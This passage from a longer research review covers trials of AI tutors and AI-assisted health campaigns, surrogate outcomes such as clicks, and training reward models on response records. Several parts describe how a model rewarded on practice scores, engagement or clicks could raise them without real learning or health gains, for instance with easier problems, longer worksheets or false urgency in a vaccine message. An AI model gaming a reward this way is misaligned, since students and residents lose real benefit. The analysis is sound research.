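Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes built two of their four weekly lessons around Gemini, Google's AI model, in a mode that mostly asks guiding questions. Students worked in pairs, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 SD more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students usually gain little in a year.

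The test in Sierra Leone largely avoided the problem of the ten skills. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote it and processed the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered the topics taught during the trial, and the other half covered the wider curriculum and material from earlier grades. But students took the test as the trial ended, so they had little time to forget what they had learned. Students who started out stronger also gained more, which widened a gap that the average gain does not show.

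*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended short remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, those sessions used Khan Academy, an online practice site, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving them the answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and software. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or by an estimated 0.14 for students who took part for a full year.

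Those gains are about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI, and students rarely used the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but they messaged it in only 17% of the practice sessions where they made a mistake. Of their messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the tutor to open automatically, but students used it no more than before.

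Oreopoulos and Low measured achievement with MAP, a test the district gives three times a year. Khan Academy also uses each student's MAP results to choose practice topics in the areas MAP covers, so the practice closely matched the test. The researchers had named Tennessee's annual state test in advance as a second main outcome, but those results weren't ready when they published in August. The state results will provide the kind of comparison that Koretz and Barron made in Kentucky.

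The loss came from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), of 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors. About half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online course activities by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, it lowered grades by 0.29 SD, though the statistical support was weaker. Liu and colleagues also found no improvement in homework scores, whereas practice scores rose in Turkey.

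The assistant itself probably did not cause all of this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those did so in a single session. If it affected only the students who used it, an average loss of 0.29 SD would mean their grades fell by about 1.9 SD, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Access could have affected other students too, for example if instructors answered fewer questions themselves. But final grades also depend on how each instructor marks, and with so few instructors, a few strict ones in one group could create a sizeable difference.

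Another university trial, which didn't measure learning by final grades, found a gain. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers measured learning with uncurved scores, mostly from supervised pen-and-paper exams. Students in the classes with AI gained 0.32 SD relative to the others. The trials used different tools as well as different tests, so their opposite results can't be attributed to the outcome measure alone.

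How much students used the tools probably explains more of the overall pattern. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes spent at least 12 hours with it, because their teachers had made it part of the lesson. In Tennessee and Maryland, students had to decide to ask for help, and most didn't. The comparison groups also differed. Many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo were using other practice software, while the classes without Gemini in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. Because of these differences, the three numbers don't measure how well AI teaches.

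### Which score to train on

These researchers gave existing models instructions and compared students who had access with those who didn't. None of them trained a model on the scores. Other teams have come closer, for instance by training language models to predict test scores. Anyone who wanted to train a tutoring or worksheet-writing model on students' results would still have to choose among the same few measures.

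| Signal | Cost | Delay | How it can rise without more learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | Almost nothing | Minutes | Easier problems, or hints that contain the answer |
| Engagement, such as time spent or messages sent | Almost nothing | Minutes | Chat, games and needlessly long exercises |
| Immediate unaided test | Class time and fresh questions | Hours or days | Drilling methods that students soon forget |
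| Delayed unaided test | The same, plus tracing students who have moved | Months | Neglecting untested skills, if the questions are predictable |
| Course grade | Nothing extra | A term | Lenient marking, or credit for homework done with AI |

Students can't learn from a tutor they don't use, but a link between engagement and test scores doesn't show that the tutor helped, because students who use a tool a lot may differ from those who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor, among 6,000 middle school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all, but Barshay notes that they may simply have been more motivated. If a school relied on such a correlation and rewarded its model for time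 spent on worksheets, the model could make the worksheets longer without teaching students more algebra.

Scores on an unaided test are much harder to inflate, especially if the test is delayed. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, tested AI help during mathematics practice. The help made students more accurate on the next question, but a week later the gains were small and uncertain, and clearest on the material students had practised. A model trained on next-question accuracy would have received a strong reward for an effect that mostly faded within a week.

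Delayed tests provide very little information about any single worksheet. Suppose a better worksheet raises a student's score on a test months later by 0.02 SD, which would be a large effect for one worksheet. By the standard formula, a school would need about 39,000 students for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it adjusted for students' earlier scores, it might need only 14,000. Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD in practice scores, which a model can produce by making the problems easier, takes about 175 students for each version. Practice scores are therefore the easiest signal to game and also by far the easiest to train on, while a large school district couldn't compare more than a few pairs of worksheets a year by their lasting effects.

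A school also has to connect each score to the text the student saw. Google and Fab AI recorded more than 113,000 messages in Sierra Leone but couldn't match them to individual test results because students shared devices. They hope to link particular tutoring moves to learning in future trials, and a reward would need that kind of data. Missing students can also bias the records. In Tennessee, students left the remedial sessions when they caught up, and Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have excluded the program's successes. A school that trained a model only on data from students still in remedial classes would underrate its best worksheets.

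*StudentBench* (2026) suggests a partial solution. It compares AI tutors by how much students improve on questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and hides the final test from the tutors so that they can't teach its questions. This works well for comparing finished tutors, but it wouldn't be enough during training. A model rewarded thousands of times based on the same test would drift toward teaching whatever the test covered, even without seeing the questions. The school would have to keep drawing new questions from the whole course throughout training.

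## Measuring what a health campaign has achieved

A school sees its students again at the exam, but a health department that texts residents usually never learns what they did next. A message typically reduces flu through a series of steps: a resident sees it, clicks the link, believes what they read, decides to get vaccinated, gets vaccinated, and then avoids an illness they would otherwise have had. Some people drop out at each step, and others skip steps, for instance by reading the clinic's address in the message and walking in without clicking the link. Campaigns mostly report the early steps because those are the easiest to count.

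### From exposure to health

Exposure is the weakest evidence of success. An account of *Living Proof*, a San Francisco campaign about recovery from addiction, lists over 210 million impressions among its "measurable returns". An impression is one display of an ad, so this is about 250 displays per resident of the city, but the total doesn't show how many people read one. Visits to the city's behavioral health website nearly doubled, which is better evidence because visitors had to do something. But a visitor could be a worried parent or a curious student rather than someone ready to start treatment.

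Campaigns measure *belief* with surveys. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz et al., 2023) combined more than 800 randomised experiments on COVID-19 vaccine advertising by 174 public health organisations. The campaigns reached 2.1 billion people on Facebook and Instagram and cost about $40 million. On average, they shifted people's answers by close to 1%, at about $3.41 per person influenced, and were especially good at teaching people how to get a vaccine.

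Athey and colleagues also estimate a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, but they inferred the number of vaccinations from survey answers, using separate data on how such answers correlate with vaccination rates. Their two cost estimates imply about six extra vaccinations for every ten people whose answers changed, which may be too many. People who already favour vaccines tend to give favourable answers and also to get vaccinated, so answers and vaccination rates would correlate even if an ad changed only what people told a survey.

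*Intention* is closer to action, but a change in intention often produces a much smaller change in behaviour. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). On average, the interventions strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36.

Two trials of AI chatbots also show that people's intentions and actions do not always change together. Both concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot to the parents of girls in 90 Chinese middle school classes for two weeks and compared them with parents in 90 other classes, analysing 2,671 parents in all. About 70% in each group said at the end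 that they were willing to vaccinate their daughters, slightly fewer than at the start, and the chatbot made no detectable difference to this. Yet 7.1% of parents with the chatbot booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 1.8% of the others, an effect that a survey of intentions would have missed.

Most of those parents had only made an appointment. Within the two weeks, 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group received the vaccine. Most families had to pay for it themselves, which helps explain why so many willing parents did nothing. The chatbot may have helped mainly with practical steps, since 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the other group.

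Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) describes the other trial, which found the reverse. Researchers randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to a three-minute conversation with one of two chatbots, to their government's written materials or to nothing. The written materials and both chatbots made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate their child. After 45 days the chatbots' effect had gone, but the written materials still had a modest effect. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received nothing, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small increase.

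The best evidence on *action* comes from pharmacy records. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), Katherine Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to receive one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination or no reminder. Over three months the reminders raised vaccination at the pharmacies by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from about 29.4% to 31.4%. Some of the additional patients vaccinated there might otherwise have gotten the shot from a doctor, so the increase in total vaccination could be smaller.

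The most successful reminder told patients, in two texts three days apart, that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Neither experts nor members of the public had predicted that it would do best. It resembles the county's invented message about a dose reserved until Friday. Walmart's wording was defensible because its pharmacies did have vaccine to give, but scoring messages by the number of vaccinations would reward the false version too.

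A county can't measure the last step, from vaccination to health, for itself. With a 2.0 percentage point increase in vaccination, it takes 50 reminders to produce one extra vaccination. Suppose that 8% of unvaccinated residents catch flu in a season and that the vaccine halves their risk. Then it takes 25 vaccinations, and so 1,250 reminders, to prevent one case, not counting anyone the patient would have infected. Reminders to 100,000 residents would prevent about 80 cases, far too few to notice given how much flu normally varies between mild and bad winters. Medical researchers have already measured how well flu vaccines work, so the county can rely on their results and count vaccinations, as long as it also knows how old and how ill the people getting them are.

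### When clicks rise and bookings fall

A county that sends each of two vaccination messages to 100,000 residents may be tempted to compare them by clicks, because vaccination records take time and money to obtain.

| Per 100,000 residents reached | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of clickers who book | 10% | 6% |
| Bookings | 300 | 240 |

Message B gets a third more clicks than Message A but a fifth fewer bookings. If B had only attracted another 1,000 people who were curious but had no interest in a vaccine, bookings would have stayed at 300. They fell to 240, so B must also have lost at least 60 people who would have booked after reading A. Perhaps A mentioned that the vaccine was free and available on Saturdays, and B replaced this with a teasing question about the coming flu season.

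Used this way, clicks are a *surrogate outcome*, a measure that stands in for the result people care about because it is available sooner or costs less to collect. The example illustrates the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the result, even though the two normally go together. In both groups, residents who clicked were more likely to book than those who didn't, yet the county would lose bookings by choosing the message with more clicks.

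In a notorious example from medicine, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because these heartbeats are a sign of a higher risk of death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. By 1991 its investigators had reported 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

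### Predicting vaccinations from early signals

A single surrogate can easily miss part of what a message does. In 2019 Susan Athey, an economist who also worked on the study of vaccine advertising, joined Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang in proposing to combine several early signals into a *surrogate index*, which is a prediction of the later outcome. The county could build one in three steps:

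1. Take past residents whose early behaviour and later vaccination are both on record, and fit a statistical model that predicts vaccination from the early behaviour, along with facts such as age.
2. Randomly assign new messages to residents and record only their early behaviour.
3. Use the model to predict each resident's chance of vaccination, then compare the averages.

Estimated effect of B = average predicted chance with B − average predicted chance with A

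This gives a result within days, but it depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. The first is that who gets which message depends only on chance or on known characteristics of the residents. The second, called *surrogacy*, is that once the county knows a resident's early behaviour and characteristics, knowing which message they received doesn't help predict whether they will get vaccinated. The third, *comparability*, is that early behaviour predicts vaccination in the new experiment as it did in the old records. A vaccine shortage in the earlier year would violate this third assumption, because many of the residents who clicked would have found no appointment.

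Messages A and B violate surrogacy because the chance that a person who clicks will go on to book depends on which message they clicked. An index that used only clicks, built on records from Message A, would apply that message's 10% booking rate to all clickers. It would predict 400 bookings for Message B, when the true number is 240. Later signals, such as whether the resident opened the appointment calendar, would probably capture some of the difference.

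Surrogacy can fail even if the early signals capture every way a message affects the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unrecorded factor may influence both the early behaviour and the later result. For instance, residents who worry about their health may click more and also get vaccinated more. Part of the correlation between clicks and vaccination then comes from worry, so the index overestimates how much a message increases vaccination by producing extra clicks.

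Businesses have had some success with the method. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied it to 200 experiments at Netflix, comparing predictions made after two weeks with results after two months. About 79% of the changes that the index would have approved also passed at two months. But the index would have approved only 65% of all the changes that passed at two months, so Netflix would have needed about 53% more experiments to find as many improvements.

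*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a surrogate index on discounts for Boston Globe subscribers. With a few months of data, the index estimated the discounts' effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual 18-month figures did. Choosing recipients by revenue in the first one to six months, instead of by the index, was not detectably better than the newspaper's existing policy.

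These companies can follow the same account for months, and early viewing or payments are closely related to later viewing or payments. A county has much less data, with a click on Monday and perhaps a pharmacy record in November. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) says that practitioners also use the term loosely for any formula that turns a short-run effect into a long-run estimate. A county that multiplies its clicks by 10% and reports the result as bookings is using such a formula.

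### Using a language model as the test reader

Instead of waiting for clicks, a county could ask a language model how residents would react. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat the model's answer as a surrogate for the human response, under the same assumptions of surrogacy and comparability. They tested this on 417 of Upworthy's headline experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real readers, questions lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, asked to predict the rate for each headline, also predicted a drop, but only 39% as large.

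The researchers then used real click data to learn how the model's predictions related to actual clicks, and corrected the predictions. Their best estimate was 0.079 points, about a third smaller than the human result but statistically compatible with it. This correction requires results from people who read similar messages. A new kind of message may work in a way that the correction doesn't cover, and Persson and colleagues warn that the assumptions are hardest to justify where a model would save the most effort. For a long-term outcome such as vaccination, the county would need two surrogates in a row, with the model standing in for clicks and clicks for vaccinations, and an error in either could make the estimate wrong.

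Clicks may be a good guide to which residents will get vaccinated but a poor guide to which changes of wording will increase vaccination. Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that either kind of predictive value can exist without the other. Anyone who trains a model on clicks needs evidence that clicks predict the effect of wording changes, because training keeps changing the wording.

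Schultzberg compared changes in clarity with changes in clicks across 183 headline changes at Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for measurement error, clarity explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. To keep the risk of choosing a headline that didn't increase clicks below 10%, an editor would have needed a clarity gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change had to be tested with real readers.

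If clarity has so little to do with clicks, as the same result suggests, training a model on clicks does little to reward clear writing, which is another problem for a health department. But Upworthy's readers were looking for entertainment, and residents who need a clinic's opening hours may behave differently.

A county could test whether clicks predict vaccinations by collecting past messages for which it had measured the effect on both, and checking whether the two rose together. It would need many such messages. In Schultzberg's simulations, which assumed a fairly strong relationship, one in five collections of 100 changes produced a decision rule that exceeded its own limit on mistakes. With 400 changes, about one in seventeen did. The county would also have to keep measuring vaccinations for a random share of the messages it chose by clicks. Otherwise it wouldn't notice if clicks stopped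 predicting vaccinations.

### Why campaigns settle for clicks

Direct measurement avoids all these assumptions, but it can require a huge audience. A standard formula gives the number of people who must receive each of two messages for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

People per message = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

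Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who respond to each message.

| What the experiment compares | Response rates | People needed per message |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on two messages | 3.1% and 3.3% | About 121,500 |
| An outcome 20 times rarer, with the same relative rise | 0.155% and 0.165% | About 2.5 million |
| Vaccination with and without a reminder, at Walmart's rates | 29.4% and 31.4% | About 8,300 |
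| Vaccination after two slightly different reminders | 31.4% and 31.9% | About 136,000 |

The first two rows show why Meta trained on clicks and not on purchases. Their numbers assume that views are independent, but ten views by one person provide less information than one view by each of ten people, so the real numbers can be higher. Few counties have the 5 million residents needed to compare two text messages.

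But vaccination isn't always rare. If nearly a third of the people on a list would get a flu vaccine without a reminder, a county with access to pharmacy records could test whether its reminders work by sending them to 8,300 people and withholding them from another 8,300. To detect a difference of half a percentage point between two decent reminders, it would need 16 times as many people. A county can therefore check a finished campaign against vaccination records much more easily than it can train a model on them, because training depends on many small comparisons between wordings.

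### What AI-assisted campaigns have measured so far

The most thorough field test of AI in a public health campaign measured the actions of health agencies rather than residents. Chan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Living health-promotion campaigns for communities in the United States*, built a system at the University of Pennsylvania that finds existing social media posts about HIV prevention for agencies to share. They trained a classifier to recognise "actionable" posts, which recommend something, explain how to do it or describe what other people do. Only 607 of the 13,314 posts in their training data qualified. The system ranked new posts by the classifier's score, used likes to break ties, and passed the top 200 to a researcher, who removed any that conflicted with official advice.

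In an online experiment, 260 gay and bisexual men rated the posts the system selected as more useful, accurate and relevant than random posts about HIV. Chan and colleagues then sent recommendations to 19 health departments and community organisations serving 42 counties, for eight weeks each. The system selected about half the recommendations, the rest were picked at random from the remaining posts, and staff didn't know which were which. The staff shared selected posts 273 times and random ones 39 times. Chan and colleagues describe the selected posts as six times as likely to be shared, though their statistical estimate is closer to seven.

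Random posts are a weak baseline, since many posts that mention HIV are of no use to a county health department. Total reactions are also a misleading measure of the public's response, because agencies shared many more of the selected posts than the random ones. The selected posts drew 241 likes, replies and other reactions in total, against 53 for the random posts, but they averaged 0.9 per post against 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

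Dolores Albarracín, who led the project, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the studies hadn't tested whether recipients changed their behaviour. The next step was to be a randomised trial with Philadelphia residents. In a follow-up in Philadelphia, *An AI-Assisted Tailoring of Actionable HIV/HCV and Substance Use Treatment Messages*, 100 people who use drugs rated messages that the researchers had paired with local services. They gave the selected messages 3.11 out of 4 for actionability and the comparison messages 2.82, and also reported stronger intentions to change. The study didn't record whether anyone got tested or started treatment.

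Researchers can measure whether a health campaign changes what people do. *Social Media Intervention Based on the Information-Motivation-Behavioral Skills Model Promotes HIV Testing* reports a randomised trial of a campaign on the Chinese app WeChat. More men took an HIV test in the group that received the campaign than in the comparison group.

Two evaluations from 2026 measured changes in people's beliefs but not in their behaviour. The research organisation NORC tested CommsCompanion, an AI tool that helps public health staff draft messages, and Akari, which helps people who make health content for social media. NORC's *Evaluating the CommsCompanion AI Tool for Public Health Messaging* and *Evaluating the Akari AI Platform for Health Content Creators* describe nearly identical designs. In each, about 1,000 American adults answered questions about their health knowledge, attitudes and beliefs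 before and after seeing content made either with the tool or without AI. NORC delivered its findings to the clients by July, but its public descriptions don't include any results.

Even favourable results would leave most of the chain untested, because the participants saw the content as part of a survey and didn't have to notice it among everything else on their phones. With about 500 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more in a belief that half the public holds. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower that threshold somewhat. The vaccine advertisements that Athey and colleagues studied had changed answers by about one percentage point.

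## Building a reward from records of how people responded

A county that has texted its residents for several winters has a list of old messages and the number of people who clicked or booked after each. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of new messages that have no results on the list, so the reward model scores them according to what did well in the past.

### From pairs to a score

Reward models usually learn from pairs. Suppose the county sent messages A and B to similar residents and A got more bookings. The reward model gives each text a score, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference into a probability:

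Chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), where *d* = score of A − score of B

Here *e* is about 2.718. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a two-point difference gives 88%, and a three-point difference gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every text's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the actual winner. If A won, the penalty is 0.31 when the model scored A one point higher than B, and 1.31 when it scored A one point lower. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total penalty over all pairs, which pushes winners' scores up and losers' scores down. Because the score depends on the words, the adjustments also affect the scores of new texts. If messages that mention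 free parking keep winning, a new message that mentions it will tend to score higher.

The neighbourhood network Nextdoor built a reward model for email subject lines from such pairs. According to *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), Nextdoor showed two groups of users different subject lines for the same post and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate the winner.

That label can be wrong when clicks are rare. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) gives a real example in which two headlines for the same article got 19 clicks from 3,017 views and 26 clicks from 2,974 views. The second headline's click rate was almost 40% higher, but two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much in more than a quarter of such tests. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns partly from chance differences.

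Doubtful winners are common even in professional collections. Dooskin (2026) rechecked 336 tests in a marketing agency's library and found that 44% of the declared winners had not won by a statistically significant margin. The report, *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, comes from a company that sells predictions of web page tests. Jung and An, whose headline experiments appeared earlier, avoided doubtful winners by training and testing their pairwise model only on pairs with a significant difference. They also trained a model on the full counts of views and clicks, which preserve the size of each win. This model picked the winner in 87.4% of test pairs, compared with 85.5% for the model that learned only which headline had won.

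### Why raw response rates mislead

A county has far more ordinary records than fair pairs, so it may want to train the reward model to predict each message's booking rate directly. But a message's booking rate also depends on who received it. For example, staff might have sent a plain reminder mostly to older residents and a new message, which lists the clinic's evening hours, mostly to younger ones.

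| | Plain reminder | Evening-hours message |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 480 of 8,000 book (6%) | 140 of 2,000 book (7%) |
| Under 65 | 20 of 2,000 book (1%) | 160 of 8,000 book (2%) |
| Everyone | 500 of 10,000 book (5%) | 300 of 10,000 book (3%) |

The evening-hours message did better in both age groups, yet its overall rate is lower. A reward model trained on the bottom row would give a lower score to any mention of evening hours. Age is a *confounder* here, meaning it influences both which text people receive and how they respond.

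Timing can also affect an answer's score regardless of its quality. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, examined answers on Academia Stack Exchange, a site where academics answer questions and vote on the replies. Answers posted on Mondays had higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions followed the same pattern and got more views early in the week, so the Monday answers had probably reached more readers without being better.

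Loghmani then added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the altered answers. The original model used the word "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers. A model trained by imitation used it in 13.7%, close to the one in seven answers that would carry the greeting if posts were spread evenly over the week. A model trained to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers used it in 21.2%, so preference training made a meaningless phrase more common than it was in the data.

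A third source of confounding is that people choose what to read. If an optional algebra worksheet attracts the most eager students, its high scores partly reflect the students. A teacher may also save the easiest worksheet for a struggling class, which makes the low scores weak evidence about the worksheet itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn that such differences between users can mislead reward models for chatbots too.

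The title of Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency's 2024 paper states the general point: *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*. The county needs to know how changing a message's wording affects bookings, but its log shows only which messages were associated with bookings.

Randomised tests, which companies call A/B tests, solve most of this. If a computer randomly assigns one of two messages to each resident and sends them all on the same morning, the two groups will be about equally old, busy and worried about flu. Both messages also promote the same article or clinic, so its appeal can't be mistaken for an effect of the wording. Loghmani mentions work by Panagiotis Angelopoulos, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, who trained a language model on A/B tests of email subject lines and found that its lines drew more clicks than human-written ones. The random assignment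 has to work, though. Jung and An discarded more than six months of Upworthy's experiments because the site had not assigned readers to headlines evenly.

Teams without randomised tests can look for accidental ones. Singh and colleagues did this by pairing near-identical tweets that the same company account posted within 45 days of each other, so the size of the account's following could hardly explain the difference in likes. They also found no significant correlation between the time separating two tweets and the difference in their likes. But a company may reword a post because something has changed, such as a product coming back into stock, and the effect of that news would then be wrongly attributed to the new wording.

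### How much ordinary records are worth

Loghmani used Upworthy's experiments to measure how much a team loses by having only a log. Loghmani kept one randomly chosen headline from each experiment to create records similar to an ordinary website's. A model trained on these records scored 0.74 at telling better headlines from worse ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same model trained on the experiments scored 0.82. Some of that gap must be due to the amount of data, since the artificial log contained only about 26% of the headlines. Larger models did better with either kind of data, but the gap stayed about the same.

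The log also made it harder to choose the training settings, because the settings that best predicted click rates in other logged data were not the best at picking winners in real experiments. A team with only logs would therefore tend to choose the wrong settings and have no way of finding out.

One remedy is to estimate the confounder's effect and subtract it before training:

Recorded response = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + chance

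Loghmani tried this on sports headlines with simulated popularity scores. In the harder of two simulations, a positive tone made a headline more popular, but sad events drew bigger audiences, and this roughly cancelled the advantage of a positive tone. Training on the uncorrected scores raised the headlines' average positivity only from 0.45 to 0.49. Giving the reward model each topic's popularity barely helped. Subtracting the estimated effect of that popularity raised positivity to 0.85. Training on the true effect of tone, with some random noise, raised it to 0.88.

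The correction worked so well partly because Loghmani had built the confounder into the simulation and knew what to subtract. A county can adjust for age or the week of the flu season if it has recorded them, but not for a rumour about side effects that spread through one neighbourhood on the day the messages arrived. It can usually randomise its next mailing for a few hundred dollars' worth of staff time, which is a better use of effort than correcting an old log.

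### Asking a model or training it

A simpler option is to skip the records and ask a capable chatbot which message will do better. In Jung and An's headline comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 picked 72.1% of the winners this way, while their own model, with only 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), picked 86.5% after training on clicks.

Model size doesn't explain most of the difference. Jung and An also trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, and it reached 83.2%. Even a basic statistical classifier trained on the winners did slightly better than Opus. Showing Claude Sonnet 5.5 the ten most similar training pairs, with the answers, didn't close the gap either. It got 71.2%.

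Readers tended to click less on headlines with question marks. For example, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew clicks from 1.20% of viewers, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew 0.27%. When asked to choose, Opus and the untrained small model both picked the Batman headline. The small model preferred question marks whether Jung and An asked which headline it would click or which had the higher click rate. Opus leaned against them, but less than half as strongly as readers did. After training on the winning headlines, the small model avoided them about as strongly as readers did.

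People seem no better at this than models. *LOLA* (2024), which also used Upworthy's headlines, reports that 4,571 human guesses were about as accurate as chance. Dooskin asked 15 experts to predict the winners of web page tests. They often agreed with one another but did no better than chance. AI judges with different prompts or underlying models also agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the results. So a county that gets the same answer about a message from five chatbots has learned little more than it would have from one.

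Training on behaviour has a clear advantage only where the words largely determine the response. For likes on 200 new short videos, with still frames included, Jung and An's trained model was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the model that was only asked. For news clicks, when both models had a list of what the reader had clicked before, Sonnet picked the clicked article in 38.6% of 3,000 cases and the trained model in 38.1%. Guessing would have been right in 21.8%. On watch time, the trained model was right in about 56% of 1,000 comparisons, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Time spent on an algebra worksheet may be similarly hard to predict, since it depends on the student's circumstances that evening as well as the text.

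The 86.5% result also makes the task look easier than it is. It covers only pairs with a clear winner, and just 67% of the test experiments contained such a pair. When the trained models had to pick the best of all the headlines tested for an article, typically about four, they succeeded less than half the time. Reinforcement learning is closer to this harder task, because the writing model produces several similar attempts and the reward model has to rank them.

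All the headlines came from one English-language publisher between January 2013 and April 2015. Its readers mostly arrived through social media, and the records contain no information about who they were. Jung and An trained on experiments from before October 2014 and tested on later ones. This split shows that the patterns lasted a few months, but not whether they still hold.

### Predicting what students will learn

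Schools have even fewer usable records than health departments because a worksheet's lasting effect on exam scores is hard to detect, so researchers have tried to replace the records with a language model's predictions.

*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) describes an early version. One model wrote mathematics worksheets. A second model read a worksheet, a test question, and a description of an imaginary eighth-grader with two skills rated from 1 to 5. It estimated the chance that this student would answer the question correctly after doing the worksheet. The worksheet's score was the average of these estimates over all the test questions, and the first model used the scores of earlier worksheets to write new worksheets.

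Before using these scores, the researchers checked whether GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could reproduce two established findings about teaching. One is that step-by-step guidance helps beginners but can hold back more advanced students. The model's predictions for 120 imaginary students matched both findings. However, its training data may have included textbooks that describe them, which weakens this support.

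Teachers then compared worksheets from different stages of the process, and the model's judgments correlated at 0.66 with the teachers' preferences. Teachers sometimes couldn't tell apart worksheets that the model scored differently. No students took a test after using the new worksheets, so the study shows only that the model often gave higher scores to the worksheets teachers preferred. Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong about results, as the predictions of web page tests showed.

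He-Yueya and colleagues had first tried having a model play the student. It would answer an algebra question as a weak student might, then read some teaching material and answer the next question perfectly, apparently no longer playing the weak student. This is a serious fault in a reward for worksheets, because it makes every worksheet appear effective.

Models have improved greatly since then, but tests against real students still give mixed results. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) built classes of up to 300 simulated students at four levels of ability. The share of them who answered each mathematics question correctly correlated with the share of real students who did at 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and the grade. Models that are good at mathematics may find it harder to imitate struggling students, so a newer model isn't automatically a better stand-in. *Simulating Students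 with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, lists a system whose simulated students correlated at 0.72 with real data.

These figures help exam writers, who want to know which questions are hard. A worksheet writer needs to know which worksheet will make students better at the hard questions, and a simulated class could rank the questions perfectly by difficulty without predicting that. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) points out that earlier work seldom even checked whether simulated students had the abilities of a particular grade.

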